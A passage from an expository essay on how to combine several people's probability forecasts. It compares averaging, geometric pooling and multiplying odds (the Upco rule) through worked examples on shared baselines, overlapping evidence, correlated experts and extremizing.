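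Each requirement suits one of Dietrich and List's two pure cases. If all members have the same information, and new information also reaches all of them, external Bayesianity is reasonable. Unanimity preservation is reasonable too, because when people with the same information agree, the group has nothing further to take into account. Geometric pooling has both properties.

External Bayesianity and unanimity preservation are no longer appealing requirements if members have separate information. Suppose three forecasters each privately learn a different fact with a likelihood ratio of 4. Their reports will be the same as if all three had learned one such fact. An externally Bayesian rule multiplies the group's odds by 4 in either case, but three separate facts should multiply them by 64. Unanimity preservation fails for a similar reason, as with the factory forecasters who all said 40%.

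### Dividing out the baseline

The correction p₀ in multiplicative pooling follows from the case where nobody has private evidence. All n forecasters then report the baseline b, and the pooled forecast should also be b. The formula gives p₀ × bⁿ, so p₀ must be proportional to 1/bⁿ⁻¹, which removes the n − 1 extra copies of the baseline.

Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, derives the same formula by assuming that each person updates by Bayes' rule, that different people's private evidence is independent given each hypothesis, and that the group accepts each person's own reading of their private evidence. People don't have to describe what they know, which may be complicated or hard to put into words. Each reports two probabilities, one based on the shared information alone and one based on everything that person knows.

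The result depends heavily on the first of these. Dietrich's figures for two people who both report 75% show how much:

| Shared baseline | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98.8% |
| 25% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% |

With the reports fixed at 75%, a higher baseline produces a lower answer because it means that the private evidence was less favourable. In the last row, each person's private evidence lowered their probability from 90% to 75%, and combining both pieces of evidence lowers the group's probability to 50%.

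People who read the same shared information may still disagree about what it supports, so they start from different baselines. In that case, Dietrich pools the baselines and multiplies the pooled odds by the factor by which each person has updated their own. Suppose one person goes from 20% to 50% and another from 50% to 80%. Both have multiplied their odds by 4. The geometric pool of their baselines has odds of 1:2, and multiplying by 4 for each person gives 8:1, or 89%. Geometric pooling suits the baselines because they rest on the same information. Dietrich shows that it also makes the final probability the same whether one person or everyone receives a new piece of evidence.

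The baseline changes whenever the group exchanges probabilities, which matters if it pools more than once. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people trying to learn the bias of a coin. They start from a uniform prior, toss the coin privately and then pool their probabilities for each possible bias. If one has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other 30 heads in a different 100, geometric pooling leaves them as if they had seen 50 heads in 100. The proportion is right, but the result reflects only half as many tosses as they made. Multiplying their probabilities instead correctly gives the equivalent of 100 heads in 200.

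Now suppose they each toss once and pool, then toss once more and pool again. One sees heads and then tails, and the other sees tails twice. If they multiply both times, they end up as if they had seen two heads in six tosses instead of one in four, because the second product counts the first two tosses again. Pettigrew and Weisberg take this as a reason to prefer geometric pooling for repeated use, since it at least keeps the proportion of heads right. The two could also divide out the opinion they shared after the first round, which gives exactly one head in four tosses but requires somebody to keep track of what has become shared.

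### A company that bets on its average

*Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) shows how averaging its members' probabilities can guarantee that a group loses money. The board of a fictional company, Acme Corp, has two equal blocs. One thinks an anvil factory has a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other thinks the reverse. Both blocs consider the outcomes independent, so both give a probability of 5/9 that exactly one factory will succeed.

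A stockbroker offers the board a $20,000 bet that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. At a probability of 5/9, the bet is worth about $20,560, so the board accepts. A year later, the anvil factory has failed, and the broker offers an $18,000 bet that pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The blocs still disagree about the balloon factory, but their average probability is 1/2, so the bet looks worth $18,500 and the board accepts again. It has now paid $38,000 and will receive $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered a second bet that paid if the balloon factory succeeded too, and the board would have lost the same amount.

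Neither bloc would have been certain to lose betting on its own probabilities, because each would have accepted the second bet after one result for the anvils and refused it after the other. The board would have accepted it after either result. The board can be made to lose because its average changes in a way that doesn't follow from its earlier figures. Before the anvils failed, the averaged probabilities implied that balloons would have a 5/9 chance of success if anvils failed, but afterwards the average was 1/2.

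Geometric pooling avoids the loss. The geometric mean of the blocs' probabilities is the same for all four possible outcomes for the two factories, so each outcome gets 1/4. The probability that exactly one factory succeeds is then 1/2, and the board refuses the first bet, even though every member gives that event a probability of 5/9 and would accept.

This kind of overruling is hard to avoid. Russell and colleagues prove that no rule for two people can treat them equally, respect their agreement on every individual event, and give the same answer whether they update before pooling or the group updates afterward, on learning that an event has happened. They also prove that any rule with both this consistency in updating and eventwise independence must always copy one person.

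If a rule updates consistently, never jumps when opinions change slightly and treats all outcomes alike, it must be a weighted geometric rule. But the weights in this theorem can sum to more than 1, so the plain product also meets these conditions. Learning for certain that an event has happened multiplies each outcome's probability by 1 or 0, so counting such evidence twice changes nothing. The argument against averaging is therefore no reason to prefer geometric to multiplicative pooling, or the reverse.

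Consistent updating also doesn't make a group well informed. Russell and colleagues describe a rule that fixes the group's probabilities in advance and then ignores the members' opinions, except about outcomes they have all ruled out. A group that follows this rule can't lose money to the stockbroker in this way, but its probabilities may be terrible. The argument is strongest for a group like a company board, which will act on its pooled probabilities repeatedly.

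### How the outcomes are grouped

If the board had treated "exactly one factory succeeds" as a single yes/no question, geometric pooling would have given 5/9 instead of 1/2. The result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes before pooling.

A geometric pool can change a lot depending on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose three firms are bidding for a contract, and two analysts both give the first firm a 50% chance. One gives the second firm 49% and the third 1%, and the other reverses these. If we ask only whether the first firm will win, the geometric pool is 50%. If we pool over all three firms, the other two get √(0.49 × 0.01) = 0.07 each before rescaling, and rescaling raises the first firm to 0.5/0.64, or 78%.

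Whether 78% is sensible depends on what the analysts know. If each has learned separately that a different rival cannot win, the first firm is the likely winner, and even 78% may be too low. If both have read the same documents but disagree about the rivals, there seems to be little reason for their disagreement to raise the first firm's probability.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, uses a milder version of this as its main objection. Three experts each give a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log odds for each outcome separately gives 32.5%, so the three figures sum to only 97.5%. Readers replied that the figures can be rescaled to a third each, which is also the result of geometric pooling over all three outcomes. The essay's author answered that the probability of the first outcome then depends on whether anybody asked about the others,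 and that asking can only raise it. This is correct, and it means that whoever writes the question can raise a claim's pooled probability by splitting up the alternatives. Anyone using geometric pooling should therefore fix the list of outcomes before seeing the forecasts.

Linear pooling doesn't have this problem, but it cannot satisfy external Bayesianity. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites O'Hagan and colleagues for the point that no formula, except copying a single expert, can be externally Bayesian and also give consistent answers when outcomes are merged. It also reports the argument, made by Lindley and by Genest and Zidek, that a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief and so need not behave like one.

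### The case for averaging probabilities

The arithmetic mean of two experts' probabilities is exactly right when one expert is well calibrated and has used all the available information, the other adds nothing, and we have no idea which is which, even after seeing their figures. If they say 1% and 10%, each figure has a 50% chance of being the right one, so our probability should be 5.5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%, which is too low.

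The condition about seeing the figures is hard to meet, because forecasts often reveal something about who is informed. One reader of the essay simulated experts who start at 50%, watch the same evidence arrive, and each stop at a random time. Those who watch longer tend to reach more extreme probabilities. Averaging the log-odds gives these experts more influence than averaging probabilities does, and it did better across a wide range of settings.

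But an extreme probability is not always a sign of knowledge, because what matters is its distance from the baseline, not from 50%. In the essay's example, two experts forecast the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every sequence the same probability, about one in a million, and the other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert claims to know something about the flips, although 10% is much less extreme than one in a million.

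A second argument for the mean is that expected value is linear in probability. If a flood would cause $100 million of damage and two engineers put the chance at 10% and 0.1%, the mean implies an expected loss of about $5 million and the geometric mean of the odds implies about $1 million. A town that doesn't know which engineer to believe should use the first figure when deciding what to spend on defences. But the town can apply linearity only once it has a probability. If the engineers have separate evidence, neither mean gives the right probability, and the town should calculate the expected loss from the one that combines their evidence.

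Pettigrew (2017) argues in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* that if a group adopts anything other than a linear pool, there is some alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. This is a good reason to choose a linear pool as a compromise that all members can accept. It is a weaker reason when members hold private evidence, because each judges accuracy only by what they know. All three factory forecasters would expect 40% to be more accurate than 86%, but none of them has seen the other two's evidence.

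Scoring rules give both kinds of average some support. According to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), Neyman and Roughgarden proved that every proper scoring rule has a matching pooling rule, which guarantees the largest improvement over trusting an expert at random. For the Brier score, the matching rule is the arithmetic mean. If two experts say 10% and 50%, reporting 30% improves on a random choice by 0.04 whether or not the event happens. For the logarithmic score, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the matching rule is the geometric mean of the odds. In the same example, it gives 25% and a guaranteed improvement of 0.11. These guarantees hold whatever the experts know, so they are useful when nothing is known about how much their evidence overlaps, but they don't capture the gains from combining private evidence.

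The last argument concerns outliers. Probabilities can't go below 0, but log-odds have no lower limit, so one careless forecaster can pull the average log-odds down as far as they like. If nine people say 50% and a tenth says one in a million, the arithmetic mean is 45%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 20%. If the tenth person says exactly 0, geometric and multiplicative pooling both give 0, whatever the other nine say.

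That veto is right if the zero reflects knowledge. Suppose a coin is tossed twice, and one person sees only that the first toss is heads while another sees only that the second is tails. Each can rule out two of the four possible sequences, and together they rule out all but heads followed by tails. Geometric pooling over the four sequences gives this one a probability of 1. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's version of the example, averaging gives it 1/3 and leaves the rest on two sequences that somebody knows to be false. But forecasters also report zeros because they have rounded down or trusted a faulty model, and in those cases it is better to ask them about the zero, or to cap extreme forecasts before pooling.

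A single outlier can dominate the arithmetic mean. If nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth person says one in ten, the mean is about one in a hundred. The median is still one in 100 million, so the tenth person's mistake has no effect, but neither would their estimate if they had seen the winning numbers.

### From the state of information to a rule

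Averaging log-odds is exact in some cases, although the essay's author claims it is never the right thing to do. *Every pooling rule has its world* lists such cases, including when two reports repeat the same evidence. Averaging can also be exact when people are overconfident. If two people with separate evidence start from 50% and both report double the log-odds they should, the average of their reports equals the sum of the correct log-odds.

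The table assumes that people report their evidence accurately, except where it mentions differences of interpretation. Pooling the same two forecasts, 20% and 60%, can give anything from 27% to 77%.

| Who knows what | Rule | Result for 20% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the same evidence but interpret it differently | Geometric pooling | 38% |
| Each has separate evidence, and the shared baseline is 10% | Multiplicative pooling, with the baseline divided out | 77% |
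| Each has separate evidence, and the shared baseline is 50% | Multiplicative pooling, with no correction needed | 27% |
| Each has separate evidence, and they put the baseline at 10% and 20% respectively | Multiply both updates by the geometric pool of the baselines | 69% |
| The person at 60% knows everything the other does | Use that person's forecast | 60% |
| One is fully informed, the other adds nothing, and nobody can tell which is which | Linear pooling | 40% |
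| Some members of a larger group share evidence that others lack | None of the three exactly; the answer needs a model of the overlap | Arises only with three or more people |

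## When independently informed experts agree

The rules so far produce one probability for a whole group. A single person often faces a narrower problem, in which they have their own credence and learn an expert's credence but none of the expert's evidence.

Suppose a curator has studied the style of a painting and is 70% confident that it is genuine. She then learns that a chemist who analysed the pigments is 80% confident. They have separate reasons for the same conclusion, and together these may justify more than 80% confidence, whereas averaging would give 75%.

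Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect synergy, which occurs when a person's new credence lies outside the range of the credences that went into it. They borrow an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident in a drug dose she has worked out. An equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% confident in the same dose. If the doctor averaged the two figures, learning that her colleague agrees would make her less confident.

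Synergy doesn't require much. If the colleague is more likely to report 96% when the dose is right than when it is wrong, the report has a likelihood ratio above 1 and, by Bayes' rule, raises the doctor's credence, however high that already was.

### The Upco rule

Ideally, a person would treat an expert's report as evidence and update on it by Bayes' rule, which philosophers call conditionalization. But this requires a likelihood for every credence the expert might report. With two yes/no claims and two experts who round to the nearest tenth, there are more than 300,000 combinations. Someone who has just met the experts is unlikely to have opinions about any of these combinations.

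Easwaran and colleagues propose Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", as a shortcut. It is the plain product from the previous section, now used by one person. Someone with credence p who learns that an expert has credence q moves to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The curator's new credence is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or about 90%. In odds, the same calculation is 7:3 times 4:1, which gives 28:3. The doctor's credence becomes 99.9%. George Boole published the formula in an 1857 article on testimony, long before it got its current name.

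Upco gives the same answer as conditionalization if the person's likelihoods for the expert's report have this form:

P(expert reports q | claim is true) ∝ q

P(expert reports q | claim is false) ∝ 1 − q

For example, suppose the chemist rounds to the nearest tenth. A report of 80% then has a probability of 8/55 if the painting is genuine and 2/55 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 4, which equals the odds for a probability of 80%. Only this ratio matters, so the assumption also covers a cautious expert who nearly always says something close to 50%. In effect, the curator assumes that a person at 50% with no evidence could adopt the chemist's credence. With several experts, she must also assume that their reports are independent given whether the painting is genuine.

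Because the odds multiply, opposite reports cancel. If ten jurors who are each 80% reliable all vote guilty, their votes support guilt exactly as strongly as 1,010 guilty votes against 1,000. As Easwaran and colleagues point out, this is correct if the jurors are independent, though many people find it hard to believe. In practice, 2,010 jurors this reliable would almost never split so evenly, so a vote that close would be a strong sign that the jurors are less than 80% reliable.

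### Order, new evidence and independence

When a person averages with one expert after another, the result depends on whom they meet first. Here is what happens to someone who starts at 30% and hears from experts at 50% and 80%:

| Order | Averaging | Upco |
|---|---|---|
| 50% first, then 80% | 60% | 63% |
| 80% first, then 50% | 52.5% | 63% |
| Both at once | 53% | 63% |

The philosopher Gardiner considers this a problem for views on which people should move towards those who disagree with them. People could keep count of the opinions they have already averaged and weight each new one accordingly, which gives 53% in any order. But they would need a separate count for every claim they have ever consulted anyone about.

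Counting gets harder when the experts discuss different but related claims. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) consider a person who reads one columnist on whether a candidate will win and another on a candidate for a different seat. After each column, the reader revises their credence in that candidate's victory, then updates their other credences by Jeffrey conditionalization, which doesn't change their probabilities given a win or given a loss.

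Suppose the reader gives 30% to both candidates winning, 10% to only the first, 20% to only the second and 40% to neither. One columnist gives the first candidate 80%, and the other gives the second candidate 60%. With Upco, the reader ends up giving the first candidate 76% and the second 72%, whichever column they read first. With averaging, the reader gives the second candidate 59% if they start with the column on the first candidate, and 63% if they start with the other. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among rules meeting four conditions, only Upco always makes the order irrelevant. The rule must treat the two people alike, change its result only slightly when credences change slightly, return 50% when both people are at 50%, and give a higher result when one person's credence rises while the other's stays at 50%.

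Like other multiplicative rules, Upco gives the same result whether the curator finds new evidence before or after she hears the chemist's report. This holds only if the chemist didn't already have that evidence, since otherwise the curator would count it twice.

Upco also preserves many shared judgments of independence. Both blocs on Acme's board considered the two factories independent, but in their averaged probabilities the failure of one factory raised the other's chance of success from 1/2 to 5/9. With Upco it stays at 1/2. Easwaran and colleagues prove that Upco preserves independence whenever both people consider every answer to one question independent of every answer to another, and pool over every combination of answers. Independence can be lost if they agree only that a single pair of answers is independent, or if they also pool their opinions on a third question that depends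 on the first two.

### When Upco adds the expert's evidence

A person who conditionalizes on an expert's report may learn less than they would from the expert's evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) builds on a theorem of Dietrich's to show when using Upco on the expert's credences has the same effect as seeing the expert's data. The hypotheses must be about objective chances, such as the possible biases of a coin, and must make the two people's observations independent. The expert must also have started by giving every hypothesis the same probability.

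If the expert started from other probabilities, someone who knows them can divide them out. Someone who doesn't know them and uses Upco ends up with the same probabilities as if they had first combined their own starting opinion with the expert's, then seen all the data. Pettigrew and Weisberg think this can be good, because an expert's starting opinion may contain insight. But someone who wants only the expert's data also takes on any prejudices the expert began with.

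Ignoring the restriction to chances can produce large errors. Suppose two people with no initial view about a coin's bias each toss it eight times, separately, and each see seven heads. By Bayes' rule, each should give 80% to heads on the next toss. Applying Upco to these two figures gives 94%, but 14 heads in 16 tosses support only 83%. Their evidence is about the bias, and the next toss would be uncertain even if they knew the bias exactly. If they instead apply Upco to their probabilities for each possible bias, then calculate the probability of heads, they get the correct 83%.

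### Laypeople and experts who disagree

Suppose a layperson would adopt the credence of either of two experts if they heard only that one. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera proved that such a person cannot also plan to average the two credences after hearing both, unless they are certain that the experts will never differ.

Pettigrew and Weisberg show that Upco can resolve such disagreements if the layperson and both experts started from the same credence and the experts' evidence is independent given the truth. The layperson multiplies the experts' odds and divides once by the starting odds. If the experts say 80% and 40%, the answer depends on where everyone started:

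| Shared starting credence | Layperson's new credence |
|---|---|
| 20% | 91% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 23% |

In the first row, both experts found evidence for the claim, and in the last row both found evidence against it. Two experts whose credences are 40 points apart may therefore agree on whether the evidence supports the claim, and the layperson's credence should then fall outside the range between theirs.

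Pettigrew and Weisberg conclude only that laypeople can sometimes do this. A layperson has to know what probabilities the experts started with and whether their evidence overlaps, and the people who most need expert advice often won't know either.

### Reports of 50% and shared background

Under Upco, a report of 50% multiplies the odds by 1, which changes nothing. This is wrong if 50% is itself informative. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, someone has no idea when Bob's birthday is and gives each day a probability of 1/365. Alice then says that it is either April 8th or April 9th, with a 50% chance of each. If we treat April 8th as a yes/no question, Upco leaves its probability at 1/365. Applying Upco to all 365 days together gives the right answer, 50%.

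The authors' general remedy is to choose a different break-even point, meaning the report that would provide no evidence either way. If this is b, the new credence is

(pq/b) / (pq/b + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(1 − b))

When b is the baseline, this is multiplicative pooling with the baseline divided out. If b is 1/365 and Alice reports 50%, the listener's probability becomes 50%, even on the yes/no question.

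The same change keeps shared background knowledge from making forecasts too extreme. Three friends in Southern California want to know whether Saturday will be sunny. They all know that 80% of days there are sunny, and none has seen a forecast. Plain Upco turns their three reports of 80% into 98%. With a break-even point of 80%, each of them stays at 80%, as they should.

A listener can also move the break-even point to allow for bias. If a basketball fan tends to be too hopeful about the home team, the listener might treat a forecast of 60% from that fan as no evidence either way. A listener who starts at 50% and hears the fan say 80% should then move only to 73%.

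The theorem in *Jeffrey Pooling* supports multiplying odds but not assuming a baseline of 50%, because one of its conditions is that two people at 50% should stay there. Dietrich (2008) calculates in *Bayesian Group Belief* that if two people with separate evidence both say 50% and the baseline is 10%, the combined probability is 90%. Upco with a 10% break-even point gives this answer and is equally unaffected by order, but it fails the theorem's condition.

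### Experts who depend on one another

If two people read the same study and both move from 50% to 80%, Upco raises them to 94%. Someone who knows about the study can again set the break-even point to 80%, which keeps both at 80%.

Correcting for experts who have influenced each other is harder. Suppose a person at 80% consults two experts who each arrived independently at 60%. Upco gives 90%. But if the experts have already compared notes and used Upco themselves, each will report 69%, and the person will get 95%, because each expert's evidence now counts twice. Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving each expert a weight of 1/2, which means taking the square root of each expert's odds and brings the answer back to 90%. Similarly, if five experts seem to provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, each could have a weight of 3/5.

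These weights are guesses about the overlap, and the paper leaves open whether any simple formula can handle correlated opinions in general. Mulligan (2021), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that such opinions should be combined with a Bayesian model that explicitly represents the dependence between them, rather than with a function of people's credences.

Dividing out what everyone knows is not always enough. In a simplified version of an example from Dietrich, three jurors read the charge against a defendant and put the probability of guilt at 50%. One then hears the first witness, another hears the second, and the third hears both. If each witness's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 2, the jurors report 67%, 67% and 80%. All the evidence together supports 80%, but Upco gives 94% because it counts each witness's testimony twice, once for each juror who heard it. Moving the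 break-even point can't fix this, since it is already at the correct baseline.

### Agreement between people with the same evidence

In philosophical work on disagreement, an "epistemic peer" is usually someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it. Easwaran and colleagues use the term more loosely, for anyone who has formed an opinion reasonably, probably from different evidence and reasoning. Results about one kind of peer do not necessarily apply to the other.

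Many philosophers hold the equal weight view, which is that a person should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011) describes an analogy that seems to support this view. Two people read the temperature from thermometers that have been equally reliable in the past. If the readings differ, neither person has any reason to favour their own.

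Easwaran and colleagues think equal weight requires only that the result not depend on who holds which credence, though philosophers often take it to mean averaging. Upco also meets this requirement. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* quotes a formulation by Adam Elga, a leading defender of the equal weight view, that doesn't mention averaging and leaves room for synergy. Elga says that a person's credence in a claim should be the one they would have assigned beforehand, conditional on what they have since learned about how they and their adviser judged it.

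Agreement can be informative even when two people have exactly the same evidence, because either might have misread it. Suppose two meteorologists study the same data and both give rain a 55% chance. Each thinks the data support either 60% or 40%, and is 75% confident that the right figure is 60%. If they are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently, they can use Upco to combine their 75% credences that the right figure is 60% into a single credence of 90%. The probability of rain then rises to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%, or 58%.

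Applying Upco directly to rain would give 60%, which is not much different. But if ten such meteorologists all say 55%, applying Upco to rain gives 88%, while applying it to what the data support gives just under 60%. Their agreement can show that they read the data correctly, but it can't make the data stronger. So the requirement that a group with the same information should keep any probability its members all share is slightly too strict when the members doubt their own reading of the evidence.

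This limit does not apply when the shared evidence settles the question. Suppose two diners separately divide the same restaurant bill, and each is 90% confident that the share is $43. They can only be wrong about the arithmetic, so they can apply Upco directly, which raises their confidence to 99%. Christensen's doctors may be in the same position. Even if they worked from the same patient's chart, their agreement is strong evidence as long as they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. It would be much weaker evidence if they had both used the same dosage table, which might contain a misprint.

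## Modelling how forecasters' evidence overlaps

Forecasters in most groups share some but not all of their evidence, so neither averaging nor multiplying is exact. A decision maker who has some idea of the overlap can include it in the calculation. Otherwise, they need a rule that works tolerably well for any amount of overlap.

### Treating the reports as data

A supra-Bayesian is a decision maker who treats the forecasters' reports as data and updates on them by Bayes' rule. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, trace the idea to Winkler's *The consensus of subjective probability distributions* (1968) and to Peter Morris. Morris observed in 1974 that an expert's probability, which sums up what the expert knows, is one more piece of information for the decision maker. The name is usually credited to Ralph Keeney and Howard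 Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with multiple objectives.

The decision maker starts with a prior, then works out how probable the whole set of reports would be if the event happens, and how probable if it doesn't. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio for the set. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives the pooled odds.

Suppose a city official wants to know whether a bridge needs major repairs. One in five bridges of its age does, so the prior odds are 1:4. Two engineers inspect it, and each will report either 50% or 6%. The official knows from past inspections that each engineer says 50% for 80% of the bridges that need repairs and for 20% of those that don't. A single report of 50% therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, which takes the official from 20% to exactly 50%. For two reports, the official also needs to know how often the engineers say the same thing:

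| Reports | Probability if repairs are needed | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 64% |
| One says 50%, the other 6% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 20% |
| Both say 6% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1/7 | 3% |

If the engineers' findings were independent given the state of the bridge, the probabilities in the first row would be 0.64 and 0.04. The likelihood ratio would be 16 and the answer 80%, which is also what multiplicative pooling gives with the baseline divided out. If the second engineer always copied the first, those probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.2, and the answer would be 50%. Each engineer's accuracy is the same in all three cases.

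With only one expert, there is no overlap between experts to model. For this case, *Combining Expert Judgments*, which builds on Morris's 1974 work, proves that a decision maker should multiply their own prior for a continuous quantity by a calibrated expert's probabilities. Philosophers now call this product Upco.

### How many independent experts a group is worth

Nobody can fill in a table like the official's for a large group, so much of the literature assumes normally distributed errors instead. Suppose n experts estimate some quantity. Their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of their average is then

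σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m experts with independent errors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Experts | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.98 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and an eleventh adds only about 0.015. No number of experts is equivalent to more than 2 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

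The coin judges from earlier fit this formula. Half of each judge's flips were shared, so their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Five such judges are worth 1.67 independent judges with 20 flips each, which gives the same 33 flips as before.

A similar result holds for yes/no questions. Suppose each forecaster's evidence amounts to a normally distributed signal that tends to be higher if the event will happen, all the signals are equally informative, and any two have correlation r given the outcome. If b is the log-odds of the baseline, then

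pooled log-odds = b + m × (average log-odds − b)

The group's average should therefore move away from the baseline until it is m times as far from it as before. For the three factory forecasters, who all said 40% with a baseline of 18%, this gives:

| Correlation r | Independent forecasters m | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 54% |
| 1 | 1 | 40% |

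A modest correlation already removes much of the gain from separate evidence.

When experts differ in accuracy, correlated errors can push the best estimate outside the range of their forecasts. Suppose one economist forecasts 3% growth with a typical error of one point, and another forecasts 5% with a typical error of two points. With no other information, the best estimate is 3.4% if their errors are independent, 3% if the correlation is 0.5 and 2.3% if it is 0.8. In the last case both economists probably err in the same direction, and the less accurate one by more. Since the less accurate economist's forecast is the higher one, both forecasts are probably too high. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a general model of this kind and finds that its results are quite sensitive to the dependence.

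### What the decision maker has to supply

Even under the normal model, the decision maker has to specify ten accuracies and 45 pairwise correlations for ten forecasters. Without that model, the decision maker needs a probability for every possible set of reports under each outcome, and ten forecasters who round to the nearest tenth can produce about 26 billion different sets.

A long record of past forecasts helps in estimating the correlation. The official could count how often the two engineers had agreed on past bridges, and a weather service can do the same for its models every day. When five experts forecast a one-off event, such as whether a new treaty will survive, no such record exists, and their record on other treaties may not carry over. The decision maker then has to guess the correlation, and in the factory example, guessing 0.2 instead of 0.5 changes the answer by 16 points.

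Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, show what a decision maker can infer from knowing how each expert's forecasts depend on the facts. In their example there are three equally common types of patient. One expert can't tell types 1 and 2 apart and gives both a 30% chance of having a disease. Another can't tell types 2 and 3 apart and gives both 60%, but gives type 1 a 10% chance. If the reports are 30% and 60%, the patient must be type 2. The average risk for types 1 and 2 is 30%, and type 1's risk is 10%, so type 2's must be 50%, whereas the average of the two reports is 45%. Someone who has only the two reports can't reason this way, though a hospital with years of case files might be able to.

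### Forecasters who each see part of the evidence

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes overlap as shared information instead of correlated errors. In its partial information framework, all forecasters have the same probability model, but each uses a different part of the available information. Each reports the probability that this part supports, so all the forecasts are calibrated, and forecasters disagree only because they use different information.

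Only the information a forecaster uses matters, and this may be less than they have. Someone who predicts presidential elections only from the state of the economy has used only economic information, even if they read many newspapers. The paper contrasts this with the measurement error framework, in which forecasters all try to estimate one true probability and make random mistakes. Averaging suits that framework, but the paper argues that the framework is an implausible account of how people forecast.

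One of their examples is the two-headed coin from earlier, where the correct pooled probability for two forecasts of 2/3 depends on whether the forecasters watched the same toss.

Their second example shows that even knowing the overlap may not be enough. In a medical version, a patient has one of four equally common strains of a virus, A, B, C or D. One doctor's test shows only whether the strain is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D. Another doctor's test separates A and C from B and D. The results of the two tests are independent of each other, and together they identify the strain. The chance of recovering within a week might depend on the strain in any of these ways:

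| Strain | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 45% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 45% | 80% |
| D | 20% | 35% | 0% |

If the patient has strain A, each doctor reports 70% in all three cases, because the chances for A and B average 70%, as do those for A and C. The baseline is always 55%. Together, the two tests support 80% in the first case, 95% in the second and 60% in the third. In the third case, the pooled probability should therefore be below both reports, even though both are above the baseline. Each pair of reports is also equally frequent in all three cases, so even a long record of the doctors' forecasts would not distinguish the cases unless it included the patients' outcomes.

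### Less overlap calls for more extremizing

To get usable formulas, Satopää and colleagues assume that everything relevant to an event consists of a huge number of tiny facts, each counting for or against it, and that the event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees the total of some of the facts and reports the probability that the full total is positive. A forecaster who sees nothing says 50%, and one who sees everything says 0% or 100%. Satopää and colleagues call this the Gaussian model because the totals follow normal distributions.

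Ernst, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Bayesian aggregation of two forecasts in the partial information framework*, work out the case of two forecasters who each see half of the facts. If they report p and q, and share a proportion ρ of what each has seen, the pooled probability is

Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q)) / √(2ρ(1 + ρ)) )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a score that behaves much like log-odds. For reports of 60% and 80%, the formula gives:

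| Share of each forecaster's facts that the other also saw | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | 71% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 25% | 92% |
| 10% | 99% |

As the overlap shrinks, the two forecasters together have seen more of the facts, so fewer unseen facts could change the result. With no overlap, they would have seen every fact, and the pooled forecast would be certain.

For n forecasters who each see a share δ of all the facts, and any two of whom share a proportion λ of what they have seen, Satopää and colleagues find that the average score should be multiplied by

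m × √(1 − δ) / √(1 − mδ), where m = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

Here m is again the effective number of experts, with the overlap λ in place of the correlation. If each forecaster has seen only a tiny part of what decides the event, the square roots nearly cancel and the multiplier is close to m. Otherwise the multiplier is larger than m, because the group is closer to knowing the answer.

The multiplier therefore rises with the number of forecasters and falls as they share more evidence. The effect of expertise is less clear, because with λ fixed, a pooled forecast needs more extremizing when the forecasters are better informed, but experts who work together tend to know the same things, which reduces the need. Satopää and colleagues use this overlap to explain why teams of the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project needed little or no extremizing.

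They also prove that, except in trivial cases, the probability based on all the forecasters' information is more likely than not to be further from 50% than their average score implies. This result describes a tendency across many questions, and on any single question the right multiplier can take any value, even a negative one.

### Which way to move the average

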